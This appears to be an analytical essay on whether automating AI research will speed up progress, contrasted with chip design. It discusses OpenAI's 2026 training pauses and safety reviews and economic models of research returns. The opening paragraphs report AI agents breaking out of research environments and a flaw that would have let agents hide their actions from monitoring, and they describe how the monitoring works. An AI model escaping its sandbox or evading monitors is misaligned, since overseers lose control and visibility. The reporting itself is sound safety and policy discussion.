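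OpenAI paused again in September. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models 11 days later, on October 1, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which engineers fixed before training resumed.

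*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

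OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a fairly clear case of withholding sign-off. In its November 18 post, the company still cited Astra as its example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases and says OpenAI considers it responsible to train its leading models without live internet access.

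OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the second pause, is the most detailed attempt to build something like sign-off. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

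The guidelines also assign responsibility to particular people, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders from research and safety and to the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take both into account. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

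This is similar in form to sign-off, since a few people approve an expensive step and answer for the outcome. But chip companies sign off once, before manufacture, whereas OpenAI's reviewers may have to reconsider a run after it has started. The company is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing all affected training if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

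### Whether human approval will last

These events can support the view that human approval is a lasting limit on AI research, as it has been in chips. OpenAI added reviews and vetoes in the same year that its agents took over more of the research, which suggests that automation does not simply push people out. More capable models can also do more damage and may be better at cheating on tests, so the case for careful approval could strengthen as AI improves.

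On another reading, companies keep human approval only while it seems worth the delay, and automated checking or competition could lead them to drop it. The software company in He and colleagues' study gave up much of its human review within months because it believed AI reviewers were good enough for most changes, although nobody had shown that they were as good as human ones.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models already runs mostly without people. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a lot of computing power,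 but the monitoring delays work far less than a human review of every action would. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

Competition puts pressure on the approvals that remain. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary dated December 1, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. It proposes that all leading developers agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI had strict internal rules and was asking for common ones, partly because it found that following its own rules alone put it at a disadvantage.

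The second reading seems right for ordinary code. A company can usually reverse a bad change, and at least one has already dropped human review quickly. The evidence is mixed for the training and release of the most capable models. OpenAI accepted real delays, but its two general pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and AI agents did part of the work needed to end the second.

Technology limits how fast a factory can make a chip, but companies keep human review by choice, and a manager can cancel a safety review in an afternoon. Human sign-off on chip designs is also a choice, but it has been stable because a company that approves a bad design must pay for new masks, so competition rewards care. That incentive is weaker in AI, where a company can patch many faults later and outsiders bear part of the harm from the rest. Whether human approval lasts in AI may therefore depend on laws, liability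 and agreements between companies at least as much as on what AI systems can check.

A limit that people choose can also become stricter. A government could demand longer reviews than any company would choose, even if the technology itself required no wait. The approvals of 2026 are too recent to show whether such limits will tighten or loosen, and in particular what a company would do if a rival were ahead and its own review were unfinished.

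## What the differences imply for the pace of AI progress

Suppose that both differences from chip design are real, so that AI systems take over more and more of the judgments in AI research and little of the remaining work has to wait for a factory. The argument from chips requires the slow stages to stay with people, and in this case they would not. Whether progress accelerates would still depend on how fast the remaining human work shrinks and how quickly new discoveries get harder to make.

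### When the human share shrinks

Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2 times when people still do half of the work, 10 times when they do a tenth and 100 times when they do a hundredth, even if machines do the rest instantly. Cutting the human share from 100% to 50% raises the limit only from 1 to 2, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 to 100, and the limit disappears only when the share reaches zero.

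Research can keep speeding up without full automation, though. If the share of the work done by humans halves every year, the maximum possible speedup doubles every year while remaining finite.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law includes the first two but assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks, because it treats every project as needing every task in fixed proportions. In practice, a team with very little human time might make up for some of the shortage by running more experiments.

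Karthik Tadepalli's paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more general formula. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, now between research tasks, then unlimited AI labor can speed up research by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks only people can do | Limit if σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
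|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | about 370 |
| 1% | 100 | about 134,000 |

Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, so the last column may be far off for AI research. The column still shows how much the limit depends on σ, which matters more as the human share gets smaller.

He also estimates how fast the human share of the work is shrinking, by combining METR's measured time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in its test suite. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon moves about 60% of the remaining human work to machines. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If people did half of the work today, they would do about 3% after three more doublings, or 13 months, and the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 2x to about 30x. Other plausible fits to the data give anything from 30% to 73% per doubling. With a fixed stock of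 chips, the horizon would grow only about half as fast.

A more basic weakness of the estimate is that it ranks tasks by how long they take a person and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon. A research leader may need only five minutes to cancel a project, so that decision would count as one of the easiest tasks in AI research. This makes the estimate a poor guide to work that depends on judgment, though it is still a reasonable guide to engineering work.

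### Weak links and new tasks

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". When every task is essential, a single task can limit total output even if output at all the others is infinite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He expects economic growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

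Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for this pattern in American data. They estimated that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines on tasks already automated, about 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the gain from automation therefore came from giving machines more tasks. If AI research is similar, agents that write code ever faster will soon add little, but agents that start choosing good experiments could add a great deal.

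They also simulated a future economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when the last weak links are gone.

These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti identified the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". The simulations also cover an entire economy, including work such as farming that needs physical machines. AI research is a small and mostly digital part of that economy, and its last weak links could be automated decades before those in the rest of the economy. The weak-link argument explains why the large gains come late in the process, but not how long the process takes in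 a particular field.

New tasks can also make the human share grow again. Suppose, hypothetically, that a research project once took 1,000 hours and people still do 100 of them. Automation can then make the project at most 10 times faster. If the machines produce so many results that people need another 150 hours to check them, the project takes at least 250 hours and the maximum speedup falls to 4 times. Something like this happened with verification in chip design, and with code review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

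Jones and Tonetti leave this effect out. In their model the set of tasks never changes, and an invention such as the tractor is a better way to do an old task. They note that if every task is essential, adding new ones could easily lower output.

In chip design, people did new tasks partly because nobody had yet written software for them. A general AI system can attempt a new task as soon as it appears, so new work may stay with people for a much shorter time. The exception is work that a company deliberately assigns to people, such as the safety reviews OpenAI added in 2026. There seem to be no measurements of how quickly new human work appears in AI research, so nobody can say whether it offsets much of the automation.

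### A second reason why chips improved steadily

Even if people did none of the work of AI research, progress might not accelerate. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote him and disagree, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. In their review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating research would speed up a transformation of the economy but might not produce one by itself.

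The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes partly from chips. It appears in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labor to keep progress at the same rate.

If each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 15% more researcher-years than the one before (an invented figure), the industry would have to employ 15% more researchers every two years to keep the doublings two years apart. After 20 doublings, or 40 years, it would need about 16 times as many researchers as at the start.

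Another possible explanation for the steady pace of Moore's law is that the industry kept hiring researchers as the problems got harder, and the two trends roughly cancelled out. In that case, the steady pace is weaker evidence than it seems for the argument from chips, which is that bottlenecks in people and factories held progress down.

The explanation matters for AI because automated researchers are software. A company can expand its research workforce by improving the software, without hiring anyone. The pace of progress then depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

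### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe this race with a short equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labor. Then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

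(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Chan and colleagues then suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Writing E = kA, and c for the constant k^λ, turns the growth rate into

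(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β. The condition is usually written as

r = λ/β > 1

where r stands for the returns to research effort. At exactly 1, growth is steady. Below 1, growth slows down even though machines do everything and never wait for a person.

For values of λ and β, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast better software alone doubles the efficiency of training. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9:

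4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings completed | Length of the last one | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 months | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17.2 | 11 times |

When the pace is ten times today's, a year of progress at the present rate takes about five weeks.

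The outcome is very sensitive to r. If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8 and each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. The tenth doubling would take nearly 16 months, compared with about 12 days using Chan and colleagues' figures.

### What the calculation assumes

The 17 months begin when AI systems can do all AI research, which they could not do in 2026. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and it assumes that r stays constant, which cannot hold forever. The equation predicts infinite software quality about two months after the pace has risen tenfold, so it must stop applying before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

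The estimate is too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's rate of progress and omits the large, immediate increase in the workforce that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. There would not be useful work for all of them at once, but progress would probably jump at the start.

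The value of λ is a reason for doubt in the other direction. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This fits badly with Philip Trammell's point that research teams get in each other's way, and Tadepalli rules it out by assuming that λ is at most 1. With λ lowered to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speedup still happens, but it takes about 23 months instead of 17.

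The largest uncertainty is the value of r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli collects other published estimates, including one for computer chess with a central value of 0.83. Ho and Whitfill's estimates all fall below 1 once they account for the cost of experiments.

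The data behind these intervals are also thin. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers in each field by counting people who had published papers in it. They measured progress by the reduction in computing power needed to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run the system. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. Chan and colleagues add that r may look too high because the computing power available for training grew rapidly in the same years, and that it may look too low because most estimates ignore progress in post-training.

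So the calculation is good evidence that full automation could produce a very fast acceleration, and weak evidence that it would.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Chan and colleagues' condition applies only after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that a company could check earlier. They treat AI research as a set of loops and measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities of a loop's links gives the loop's strength.

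The simplest version of their model has two loops. In the direct loop, past improvements to algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which find further improvements. AI progress accelerates without more people or chips if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one.

The condition r > 1 applies to the special case in which research labor grows in proportion to software quality. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the direct loop then has a strength of 1 − β, or −0.01, because ideas get harder to find, and the core loop has a strength of λ, or 1.40. The sum is 1.39, which is above one. When people still do part of the research, the core loop is weaker because a more capable AI system speeds up only some of the work.

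Cunningham and colleagues then use recent data to estimate how strong the core loop would have to be. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. To give an idea of the scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. With some rearrangement, their condition becomes a product of three numbers that has to exceed one:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

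For the returns to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They take the last number, about 6.5, from the relation between the index and the computing power used in training. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

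To see whether AI systems reach this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

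This comparison suggests that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. But Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, say in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft, and that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work. It also describes only the tasks that people do, which are just part of research, so the gain in total research effort would be smaller. However, the threshold depends heavily on the returns to research. Replacing their value of 1 with Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, lowers the threshold to about 8%, which the 9% exceeds. The substitution is rough because the two papers measure research effort differently, but it shows that we can conclude little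 from the gap between 9% and 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly do anything useful in research. An average over 16 points would not show this increase. If the first eight points multiplied staff productivity by 1.5 and the last eight multiplied it by another 2.7, the total gain would still be about fourfold. But the gain per point would have risen from about 5% to about 13%, close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues also expect newer systems to be near it.

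Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could keep getting better at improving algorithms, and at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics, while their other skills improved much more slowly.

### Two conditions before full automation

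Tadepalli's paper divides the core loop into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that are already automated. Capability is the share of tasks that machines can do at all. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the company can run more automated researchers, but they still have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. Amdahl's law describes this limit. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no extra researchers. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this second limit, because it assumes that the automated part can become arbitrarily fast.

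Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must be above 1, much like r. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 combinations of plausible values he drew, but he warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the combinations, and learning its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

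In this model, machines never do all the research, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough. The argument from chips therefore depends on the human share shrinking slowly or not at all, rather than just staying above zero.

The high figure for capability depends on the estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. If judgment tasks resist automation even when they take a person only a few minutes, the share of work left to humans shrinks more slowly, and capability may be the obstacle. A shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which the model does not include, could also prevent acceleration.

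### Software and hardware together

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed. If AI systems also help to design and make better chips, they create more feedback loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

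Two loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. Take an invented example with these elasticities:

| | Effect on the speed of software progress | Effect on the speed of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% better hardware | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Software alone has a loop strength of 0.8 and hardware alone has 0.5, so neither would accelerate by itself. Davidson and colleagues' method combines such numbers by arranging them in a matrix and finding its largest eigenvalue, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. In this example it is about 1.08. Suppose software improves by 1% and hardware by 0.69%. The speed of software progress then rises by about 1.08% and that of hardware progress by about 0.75%. Each speed has risen by a larger percentage than the technology has improved, so the growth rates go up.

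In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that some quantity in the model becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

Their result makes chips seem a less reassuring precedent. Hardware progress may be too slow to accelerate by itself, but it could still strengthen an acceleration that begins in software, partly by easing the shortage of computers for experiments. But an acceleration that needed better hardware would have to wait for new factories, so it would take longer than the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

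### Four cases

The pace of AI progress therefore depends on whether AI systems take over the judgments in research, and on whether something other than the supply of research labor becomes the main limit. Possible limits are computing power, training time, safety reviews, and ideas getting harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows.

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies still set the priorities and decided which results to trust, which puts AI research in the first row of the table. The column is harder to determine because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how much computing power limits research support opposite conclusions.

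| | No other limit binds | Another limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| People keep some of the judgment | Research speeds up to a ceiling that depends on the human share, such as 10 times if people keep a tenth of the work. It can keep accelerating only while that share falls fast enough. | Research gets a smaller boost, and then grows about as fast as companies can add chips, staff and reviewers. This is the closest case to chip design. |
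| AI systems make all the judgments | Progress accelerates by itself for as long as r stays above 1. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. | Progress jumps when AI systems take over. It then grows at the rate at which computing power expands, or slows down if r is below 1. |
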